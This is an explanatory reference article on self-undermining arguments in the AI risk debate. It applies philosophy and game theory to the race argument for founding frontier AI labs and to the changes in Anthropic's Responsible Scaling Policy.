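# Self-undermining arguments in the AI risk debate, and whether self-consistency is a good test of strategy

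## What it means for an argument to undermine itself

A self-undermining argument gives a reason to reject itself. Suppose a stranger on a train tells a passenger never to take advice from strangers, because strangers have no stake in how things turn out. A passenger who is convinced has a reason to ignore the advice, since it came from a stranger. The advice may still be good, and the passenger's sister could give it for the same reason without undermining it.

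The *reflexive test* is to apply an argument to itself, to the person making it, or to everyone with the same grounds for accepting it, and see whether it still holds. The advice on the train no longer holds once the passenger applies it to the speaker.

In the debate over AI risk, people on several sides accuse each other of undermining their own positions. Critics bring this charge against companies that warn of a dangerous technology while building it, and against campaigners whose precautions might leave the world less safe. Some of these charges are much stronger than others. The tools for judging them come mostly from philosophy and game theory and predate the debate.

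### Statements that refute themselves

The philosopher J. L. Mackie set out the standard classification of self-refutation in "Self-Refutation: A Formal Analysis" (1964). More than four decades later, the historian of philosophy Luca Castagnoli still rated it the best available in *«Everything is True», «Everything is False»*, though he disagreed with parts of it.

In *pragmatic* self-refutation, the way a person presents a claim conflicts with the claim. *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth* (Brandon, 1982) explains Mackie with the example of shouting "I'm not shouting". Only the shouting causes the conflict, so the same person could have written the words on a card without refuting them.

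*Absolute* self-refutation is more serious, because presenting the claim differently doesn't avoid it. Mackie found two sorts. An example of the first is "John knows that John knows nothing". Nobody can know what is false, so if John knew this, he would know nothing, yet he would also know at least this one thing. He therefore cannot know that he knows nothing, though it may be true. An example of the second is "There are no truths". If there were none, it would be true that there were none, and that would be a truth. Mackie concludes that this claim itself must be false.

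*Operational* self-refutation arises from the commitments people make when they seriously assert something. Someone who sincerely asserts that grass is green commits to believing it, so nobody can coherently assert "I believe nothing", in speech or in writing. The claim could still be true of someone. Brandon points out that Descartes is certainly not thinking now, although he could never have coherently asserted "I am not thinking".

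One logical law covers the whole family. Let *d* stand for any phrase that turns a statement *p* into a new statement *dp*, such as "John knows that" or "I am shouting that". Then:

d(¬∃p dp) → ∃p dp

In words, if I shout that I am shouting nothing, then I am shouting something. The kinds differ in what else is true of *d*. If *dp* implies *p*, as with knowing, the left-hand side can never be true. If *p* implies *dp*, as with "it is true that", then *d* must hold of something, so the claim that it holds of nothing is false. If asserting *p* commits the speaker to asserting *dp*, nobody can coherently assert that *d* holds of nothing.

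Castagnoli objects to Mackie's proof that "There are no truths" refutes itself. The proof relies on the rule that whatever is the case is also true, and a careful defender of the thesis would refuse to grant that rule. In Castagnoli's view, a self-refutation argument may use only the thesis itself and whatever its defender grants, or has to grant because he holds it, and an argument that uses anything else is an ordinary refutation.

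The same discipline applies to *internal critique*, an objection that grants an argument's assumptions and shows that they lead to a different conclusion. Castagnoli discusses an example from Plato's *Euthydemus*. The sophist Dionysodorus has argued that nobody can contradict anybody, which Socrates takes to mean that nobody can say anything false. When Dionysodorus dares Socrates to refute him, Socrates answers that on this view refutation is impossible. He then asks what Dionysodorus and his brother have come to teach if nobody is ever mistaken. Socrates doesn't need his own theory of truth to make this objection. But an internal critique only works against people who hold the argument's assumptions, and they can escape it by dropping one.

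Such arguments also tend to prove less than they seem to. The legal philosopher J. M. Finnis used Mackie's scheme to argue that nobody can coherently deny that truth is worth pursuing, since anyone who asserts the denial must care whether it is true. Brandon replies that asserting something commits a speaker to caring about the truth of at least one statement. Finnis wanted a conclusion about all statements, and hardly anyone had ever denied the weaker claim about some.

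### Policies that defeat their own aims

Most arguments about AI recommend doing something, and a recommendation can fail in ways that a statement cannot. The best-known account of these failures comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit considers a theory, T, that gives people certain aims, and defines four ways in which T can defeat itself:

- T is *indirectly individually self-defeating* when a person who tries to achieve the aims T gives him achieves them, on the whole, less well.
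- T is *indirectly collectively self-defeating* when several people who try to achieve those aims achieve them less well.
- T is *directly individually self-defeating* when it is certain that a person who successfully follows T thereby does worse by his own T-given aims than if he had not.
- T is *directly collectively self-defeating* when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows T, each does worse by his T-given aims than if none of them had.

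The word "successfully" separates the direct cases from the indirect ones. In the direct cases, people succeed in following T, and the damage comes from what they do. In the indirect cases, it comes from trying to follow T, or from being the sort of person who always tries.

Parfit's main example is the theory that each person should make his own life go as well as possible. In one case, a driver's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and he offers the only passing motorist a large reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. The driver never does what he believes will be worse for him, and he cannot lie convincingly. Both men know he would have no reason to pay once home, so the motorist drives off. The driver has made no mistake. He is stranded because of his disposition, and a man who kept promises at his own expense would have got home. Parfit contrasts him with a thief who steals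 whenever he thinks he can get away with it and keeps getting caught. The thief is bad at pursuing his interests, which is no objection to the theory.

To illustrate the indirect collective kind, Parfit imagines a world in which everybody does nothing but try to make outcomes better. Much of human happiness comes from acting on love for particular people and care for one's own work. People in the imagined world would seldom do this, so total happiness might be much lower. A few such people in a world like ours could still do a great deal of good, so a way of life that works when some people adopt it can fail when everyone does.

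Parfit argues that a theory of self-interest cannot be directly self-defeating for one person, because someone who always succeeds in doing what is best for himself has not made his life go worse. It can easily be directly self-defeating for a group, as the prisoner's dilemma below shows. Parfit adds that all the best-known theories defeat themselves in some way, which is one reason it remains an open question whether self-defeat shows that an argument is wrong.

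A false statement, a policy that frustrates its own aim, and a speaker who does not live by what he says are three different things. "There are no truths" is false, if Mackie is right. The driver's policy rests on no false statement, but it still leaves him in the desert. Sara Uckelman, reviewing Castagnoli's book *Ancient Self-Refutation* (2010), explains that on Castagnoli's analysis even self-refuting claims may be true, though they are indefensible in discussion. The theologian John Frame describes a man who says he hates beans and then gorges on them. Observers may fairly doubt him, but nothing is wrong with the sentence "I hate beans", and the objection is to the man. A doctor who smokes is in a similar position when she tells patients to stop. Her habit may be evidence about how seriously she takes the danger, but it is very little evidence about what smoking does to her patients'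 lungs.

### Four tests

The reflexive test is too broad to use without dividing it up. The four labels that follow are this reference's own.

The *premise test* asks whether an argument's own assumptions imply that its advice is dangerous. For example, a member of a sailing club says that anyone who has sole charge of the cash box ends up stealing from it, so he should take sole charge of it himself. If his assumption is right, his proposal looks terrible. He can argue that he is an exception, but then he needs evidence about himself, which his original argument didn't include.

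An argument passes the *adoption test* if its aim is still served when everyone in a similar position acts on it. In one of Parfit's examples, each commuter gets to work faster by driving, but if all of them drive, each is slower than if all had taken the bus. In another, each fisherman in an overfished sea may do better by trying to catch more, but all do worse when everyone tries. The result depends on who counts as being in a similar position. Parfit's definitions concern the members of some group, not everyone alive, and a critic who defines the group too broadly can make almost any advice fail the test.

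Under the *means test*, an argument undermines itself if its advice depends on something the argument condemns. *Ancient Self-refutation* (2011), a review of Castagnoli's book in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, recounts a charge of this sort that the Stoic Epictetus made against Epicurus. Epicurus warned people against believing in human fellowship, and Epictetus objected that warning people at all presupposes some fellowship with them. The dependence has to be real, so a campaigner who flies to a conference to argue against all air travel has a bigger problem if the campaign cannot work without the flights than if she could have taken the train.

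The *effects test* is whether stating or following the argument brings about what it warns against. A newspaper's warning that a sound bank is about to collapse can cause the collapse by making depositors rush to withdraw their money. In other cases, following the advice causes the harm, as when someone who dreads a sleepless night tries very hard to fall asleep. Parfit mentions a related case, in which hedonists have long known that happiness is harder to reach for people who aim at it.

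An argument can fail one of these tests without failing the others. The newspaper's warning doesn't count against anything it depends on, and the commuter's reasoning contains no assumption that makes driving look dangerous. The adoption test is close to Parfit's direct collective self-defeat. The effects test covers much of what he calls indirect self-defeat, as well as harm done merely by announcing an argument, which his definitions leave out.

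### Two games and their stable outcomes

When the outcome depends on what others choose, the adoption test needs some game theory. The *prisoner's dilemma* is a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the prison story to make the game easier for an audience of psychologists to follow. In Parfit's version, the police separately question two suspects about a joint crime. A suspect cooperates with the other by staying silent and defects by confessing.

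| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 2 years each | A gets 12 years, B goes free |
| **A confesses** | A goes free, B gets 12 years | 10 years each |

Whatever B does, A serves two fewer years by confessing, and the same holds for B. So both confess and serve ten years each, although they would have served only two each if both had stayed silent.

An outcome is *stable*, or a Nash equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. *A Primer on Game Theory* explains this stability by best responses, meaning that each side is already making its best reply to the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual confession is stable. If both suspects stayed silent, each could do better by confessing.

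The *trust dilemma*, also called the stag hunt, is a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. Two hunters must choose separately between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. In the table, A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
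| **A hunts stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **A hunts hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game has two stable outcomes, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares. In either case, neither hunter gains by switching alone. A's best choice depends on the chance, *q*, that A gives to B hunting the stag. Hunting the stag is worth 2*q* to A on average, and hunting a hare is worth 1 for certain, so A should hunt the stag only if *q* is greater than one half.

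In a trust dilemma, believable evidence that the other side will cooperate is enough to make cooperation the better choice. In a prisoner's dilemma it isn't, because defecting is the better choice even against a cooperator. Cooperation becomes the better choice only if something changes the payoffs or what the players care about. People disagree about which game, if either, a race to superintelligence would resemble.

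Parfit is also wary of finding prisoner's dilemmas everywhere. In a true one, neither side's choice influences the other's, which is rare between two parties who meet repeatedly. In the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, he thinks secret research might fit the model, but he doubts that building and deploying weapons would, since each side can see what the other is doing and respond. The condition holds almost automatically among thousands of commuters, because one person's choice hardly affects the rest. It may fail among a handful of nations or corporations, such as the leading AI developers, and then self-interest alone no longer clearly favours defection.

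### The camps

The following sections examine arguments from five broad camps. Safety-motivated labs are *frontier labs* (companies that train the most capable AI models of their time) whose leaders think AI could be catastrophic and that it is better for cautious developers to be at the front. Advocates of a national race want their own country to be first to *superintelligence*, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at almost all intellectual work. Both camps rely on versions of the *race argument*, the claim that one should build powerful AI quickly because a worse actor will otherwise build it first. Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, and the online form of their view is called e/acc. Other optimists don't share that programme but expect enormous benefits from AI and comparatively little danger. Advocates of a pause want developers to stop training more capable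 systems, at least until there is good reason to think that developers can control them. The camps overlap. For example, the head of a frontier lab can favour a national race and also say that a pause would be wise if every competitor joined it.

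## Building dangerous AI because someone else will

Several of the companies building the most capable AI began with people who thought AI might be catastrophic. They relied on a version of the race argument, which in its strongest form runs like this:

1. Someone will build powerful AI soon, whether or not we do.
2. We would be more careful than the people who would otherwise build it first.
3. A lab at the frontier can influence how everyone else builds AI, through its research, its example and its standing with governments.
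4. So we should build powerful AI, and stay at or near the front.

Someone can accept this argument without thinking that building AI is safe. Similarly, a sober passenger might take the wheel from a drunk driver even if he thinks nobody should be using the road.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic began

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that his answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. The email became public in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the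 correspondence. By November Altman was planning bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

They feared a rival AI lab, DeepMind, which Google owned. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". Three days earlier he had told colleagues that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". The case for founding OpenAI depended on an estimate of what competitors would do, so a habit of overestimating them biases the decision towards building, though it may be a good rule in business.

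On 2 January 2016, less than a month after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the released copy warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its work freely might "increase the risk to the world". Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. Sutskever's reply addressed the danger of handing designs to someone unscrupulous, but not the danger that a rich new competitor would make DeepMind hurry.

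In 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety research needs frontier models, a reason for building them that is missing from Altman's email. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only people working with them could produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic also admitted that research motivated by safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

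The second part of Anthropic's case is the *race to the top*, in which developers compete to be safe and copy each other's good practices. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained the idea in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He had been vice president of research at OpenAI and had come to think it very unproductive to argue with someone else's vision. He thought it better to leave with people you trust and do the work so well that others imitate you. He said it didn't matter who won, as long as everyone copied each other's good practices. Anthropic also tells staff to "ignite" such a race in its statement of values, which appears in *Making AI systems you can rely on*.

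Amodei (2026) restated the full position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, that building it too fast would be reckless, and that Anthropic had therefore looked for a middle way.

The founders' motives were probably mixed. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises reporting by Altman's biographer Keach Hagey, who found plenty of evidence that safety worries drove the split, but also found personal slights and power struggles. Mixed motives don't refute the argument, but they are relevant to the claim to be more careful, because the founders of a breakaway lab are comparing themselves with people they have just fallen out with.

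### If I don't do it, someone else will

People used this excuse long before AI. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he points out, correctly, that if he refuses the job, somebody else will take it.

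Glover thinks the natural retort, "what if everyone did that?", fails. He draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question has to describe the act fully. The scientist is proposing that qualified people accept such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, not that all biologists make weapons. If everyone followed his proposal, the same weapons would be made. Leaving out such details gives worse answers. For example, a country in a nuclear standoff might reason that it would be best if everyone disarmed, disarm alone, and be destroyed.

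Lyons's point is a serious challenge to the adoption test, which also depends on what happens when many people act on an argument. The test still applies to AI labs because other people actually do act on the argument. When OpenAI's example or reasoning leads someone to found another lab, that lab is a consequence of what OpenAI did, and a founder who cares only about consequences still has to count it.

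Glover believes that indirect consequences like these usually defeat the excuse. The scientist could have done something useful instead. Taking the job makes the work a little more respectable among his colleagues, and he can no longer campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Working in bad faith may also corrupt him. Glover uses the term *spirals* for effects that feed on themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it.

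Small contributions to a harm count too. In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits each steal a different villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No bandit noticeably harms any one villager this time, but the villagers still lose their whole lunches. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm. By the same reasoning, a lab that adds only slightly to the pressure on its rivals is responsible for its share of the harm that results.

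Glover accepts the excuse when the indirect effects are too weak to outweigh it. He rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's declaration that lies may come into the world, but not through him. He thinks refusing on that ground can mean keeping one's own hands clean while leaving others worse off. He ends his conclusions by saying that when the excuse is sound, it may sometimes be better not to publish that fact.

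Founders of AI labs need more than the excuse that someone else will build dangerous AI anyway, because they claim to make things better. The political theorist James Christensen has studied both kinds of argument in the arms trade. *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* discusses the *inconsequence argument*, that selling weapons to an oppressive regime leaves its victims no worse off than they would have been without the sale. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* examines a bolder argument, made by British politicians about Saudi Arabia, that arming a regime can even be laudable because a better supplier replaces a worse one.

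The bolder argument works only if the better supplier displaces the worse one. The chemist who takes the weapons job keeps another chemist out of it, but a new AI lab leaves the reckless labs running and adds another source of risk. It displaces them only in the sense that it may build the technology first.

An engineer deciding whether to join an existing lab is closer to Glover's scientist, but the effect of the decision is still not simple to calculate. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that the person who takes the job in my place leaves another job empty, which somebody else then fills, and so on.

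### How many careful labs are too many?

The indirect effect that matters most here is speed. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the existing labs carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if one of them builds powerful AI first. A new lab would carry only 10%. It has a one in three chance of coming first, and its entry makes everyone hurry, which adds *d* percentage points of risk whoever wins. Without the new lab the total risk is 20%. With it, the total is:

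(2/3)(20 + *d*) + (1/3)(10 + *d*) ≈ 16.7 + *d*

Entry therefore lowers the total only if *d* is below about 3.3 points, so a lab twice as safe as its rivals does net harm if it adds four points to everyone's risk.

If *d* is 2, the new lab should enter, and the risk falls to 18.7%. The founders of a second new lab then reason the same way. They also believe that they would carry a 10% risk. They expect a one in three chance of coming first, taken from all the labs already racing in proportion to those labs' chances, and they expect to add another 2 points. On their figures, entering lowers the total from 18.7% to 18.4%, so they enter. But they are in fact no more careful than the original labs, so the true total is now 21.8%, higher than before either new lab entered.

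The table continues the example, with each newcomer making the same calculation about its chances and adding the same 2 points.

| New labs | Total risk if all are as careful as they believe | Total risk if only the first is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 21.8% |
| 3 | 19.0% | 24.5% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| 5 | 21.3% | 29.3% |

Even when every founder is right about his own lab, the third one should stay out. By then a careful lab is already fairly likely to win, so a newcomer is less likely to displace a reckless one, but it still adds its full two points. Founders would notice this only if they believed that earlier careful labs were careful, and they have tended not to. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI. In June 2026, Amodei told Bloomberg that there was no point arguing with people "when you don't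 have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026). Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started another competitor, xAI, in 2023.

Whether the argument passes the adoption test therefore depends on who counts as in a similar position. If it is founders who really are more careful, the first two in the example do some good. If it is founders who *believe* they are more careful, the argument fails badly. I think the second group is the right one, because a careless founder who believes he is careful has the same reason to act as a careful one. A 2023 essay in TIME compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint, betting he can "sprint more carefully than Bob".

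A founder can avoid the problem by offering evidence that Bob couldn't. In 2023 Anthropic said it planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. Such an evaluation is much stronger evidence than a founder's confidence in himself.

### Racing to the precipice

The example treats carefulness as a fixed trait, but in practice a lab decides how careful to be while watching its competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision.

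In the model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

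Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is ε/*n*, because the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway and its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. The outcome is stable when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

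*s* = μ/(*en*), or 1 if that is greater than 1

Adding teams lowers *s*. Each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting corners.

If each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not the others', it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap, Δ, between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to drop its safety to just below the leader's safety minus Δ. The leader cuts its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the danger to the runner-up, which happens at *s* = Δ/*e* (again up to 1), so a leader with a rival close behind takes hardly any precautions.

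With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information increases the danger here because a team takes more risks if it knows it is weak, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close. A team that doesn't know where it stands has to allow for the possibility that it is comfortably ahead and that taking risks could lose it a safe win.

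There are exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. And when teams know only their own capabilities, adding teams can reduce the danger. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk falls from about 4.7% with two teams to about 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

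In all three versions, the teams cut corners on safety but finish in the same order as they would have if none of them had, with the most capable team winning.

The model is a problem for the race argument because people who found a lab to stop somebody else winning have high enmity almost by definition. Musk's fear of DeepMind is a good example. However sincerely such people intend to be careful, they are under more pressure to cut corners than a team that doesn't mind who wins. Amodei's remark that it doesn't matter who wins describes low enmity, and a lab that really felt that way would be safer. The remark is harder to reconcile with his 2026 warning about leaving AI to authoritarian powers, though a lab could be relaxed about domestic rivals and still be hostile to a foreign government.

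Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge. Anthropic's founders instead left an existing group to start a new one, and Amodei defends this by arguing that people can change an industry more by setting an example from outside a company than by arguing inside it. The model can't settle that disagreement because it has only one race with one winner, gives every team the same enmity, and doesn't let teams talk to each other or copy each other's precautions.

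### Did the careful labs speed up the race?

The labs' own documents are the best evidence that they did. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone on the staff, and he asked to raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year each. OpenAI began as an alternative to Google, but by July 2017 it was planning to get ahead of it. In an email from that month, published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities). The list included the best AI results each year, an increase from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, and "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

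Some of Anthropic's founders had contributed even more directly while working at OpenAI, before Anthropic existed. According to Anthropic, in 2019 several of them worked out scaling laws, which showed that AI improves predictably with larger models and more training data. Partly because of that result, they led the effort to train GPT-3, which Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model. It is hard to think of a safety-minded group that has done more to show other developers how to make faster progress.

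The obvious reply is that somebody else would soon have found the same things. This has some force, because at least one rival had ample computing power. Sutskever estimated in a 2017 email that Google Brain, another Google research group, had around 100,000 graphics chips. But nobody knows whether a rival would have taken six months or four years, and the value of *d* depends on the answer.

Anthropic can also cite examples of its restraint. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and it generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable. It began deploying Claude once the gap with the best public systems had narrowed. Holding back was a real sacrifice, and it is what a lab trying to keep *d* small would do.

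Critics doubt that the restraint could last. In notes on Anthropic's core views, the software researcher Andy Matuschak objected that the company had not addressed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of which would push it to accelerate. By May 2026 the commentator Dubach was describing it in *Two Anthropics* as one of the most aggressive companies at the frontier, with a valuation of $380 billion. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, just as Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down. Matuschak's objection looks well founded in hindsight, although a lab that thinks it must be at the front to have influence would also have planned to get there.

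The evidence that careful labs made their rivals safer is weaker. Amodei's main example is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that require stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. He said in 2024 that OpenAI and Google adopted similar policies within a couple of months, and that people inside other companies had used Anthropic's policy to push for one of their own. Good practice could plausibly spread this way, but Dubach cautions that regulatory pressure on all the labs could explain the similarity just as well. Copying a policy also doesn't necessarily make a rival less dangerous.

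The argument's premises are also in tension. A founder who says that AI is coming anyway assumes that one more lab hardly changes how fast the others move, but claiming that a lab gains influence by being at the frontier assumes that the others watch it closely and respond. If Google copies Anthropic's safety policy, it would presumably also respond to Anthropic's next model by hurrying out its own.

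One answer is that the other developers were already moving as fast as they could, so a new competitor would hardly speed them up, while their safety practices could still improve a lot. This argument is coherent, and it fits Anthropic in 2021 better than OpenAI in 2015. When Altman wrote to Musk, the race he feared had one clear leader, and founding OpenAI gave that leader a serious competitor.

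In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a broader defence. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, so it isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks that, with many organisations able to build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. He is surely right that the risk isn't fixed, but developers' choices can raise it as well as lower it, and entering the race is one of those choices.

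Amodei himself acknowledged that setting a good example is not always enough. In the 2024 interview, he said that for some dangers it makes no difference if three of five companies are safe when the other two are not. He added that nobody should trust companies, including those in his own industry, to keep voluntary safety plans without oversight.

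## Safety commitments that depend on what competitors do

A lab that joins the race because its rivals are careless has to decide how careful to be while competing with them. It can promise to keep its safeguards whatever they do, and risk losing, or it can make its safeguards depend on theirs. In the second case, its rivals' carelessness is both its reason for entering and its reason for taking fewer precautions, which makes its claim to be the more careful lab less convincing.

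Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a safety commitment that depends on what competitors do. Amodei credits it with influencing OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has published every version since 2023 and explained most of the changes.

### From an emergency exception to the normal rule

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* began as a set of if-then commitments, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it rewrote them. If a model became dangerous in a specified way, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. In the policy's changelog (2026), Anthropic describes the 2024 version as keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Read plainly, this commitment was a promise to stop if the safeguards weren't ready.

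The 2023 version had one exception. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI would help prevent that catastrophe. Anthropic would consult governments first and explain its decision publicly as far as it could.

In October 2024 Anthropic extended the exception from rogue states to any frontier developer that had passed one of the policy's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own requirements, reasoning that the extra risk it added would be small. If it did, it would acknowledge how much risk AI systems posed overall, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

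Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic now keeps two lists of safeguards, one for what it plans to do regardless of anyone else and one for what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. It writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry list unilaterally. Before 2026, Anthropic would have had to invoke an exception to lower its safeguards because of a competitor, whereas its most demanding safeguards now depend on competitors from the start.

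Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since then, mostly in small ways. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. The most relevant revision here is version 3.1, which made it clearer that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks that's appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to act alone

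Anthropic's main reason is that total risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also listed what had gone wrong with the original plan. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. By the time a laboratory trial finishes, more powerful models exist. Governments had also moved slowly,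 and some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for any company to implement. The research organisation RAND judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its highest safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

These difficulties are real, but the collective argument is much stronger for some dangers than for others. Suppose five labs have models that could help terrorists make a weapon. If four labs block such requests and the fifth doesn't, the terrorists will use the fifth lab's model, and the other four will have achieved very little.

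Now suppose instead that each lab has an independent 4% chance of losing control of its own model (an invented figure). The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18.5%

If one lab eliminates its own risk and the others change nothing, the total falls to:

1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 15.1%

A lab acting alone can do a lot to prevent accidents with its own models, but little to stop terrorists who can use another lab's models. The calculation leaves out Anthropic's worry that a lab would lose its influence over the other four by pausing. But it shows that "the others won't do it" is a poor excuse for a lab to neglect dangers from its own systems.

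Anthropic's promises follow almost the opposite pattern. It will maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do. For AI that automates AI research, where much of the danger comes from the lab's own systems, it plans extensive monitoring, alignment tests and outside review, but says it can't guarantee a level of safety on its own. The cost of the safeguards seems to explain this better than their usefulness does. Anthropic found the misuse protections affordable, and it fears the later safeguards may not be.

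### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to the policy sets out three situations in which a competitor's position creates an obligation for Anthropic.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic in the lead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. |
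| **Competitors have strong safety measures.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay as needed until it does. |
| **General upleveling.** It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. |

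A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. AI reaches the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two otherwise would have. For example, if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double the pace would multiply it by 81.

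Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set it at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers could mistake that for doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic reworded it in April. In July, it revised the threshold again to exclude cases where AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is steady or slowing.

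The definition now matters a great deal because Anthropic says it has met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company announced this in a stock market filing on 10 November 2026. It based the announcement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure.

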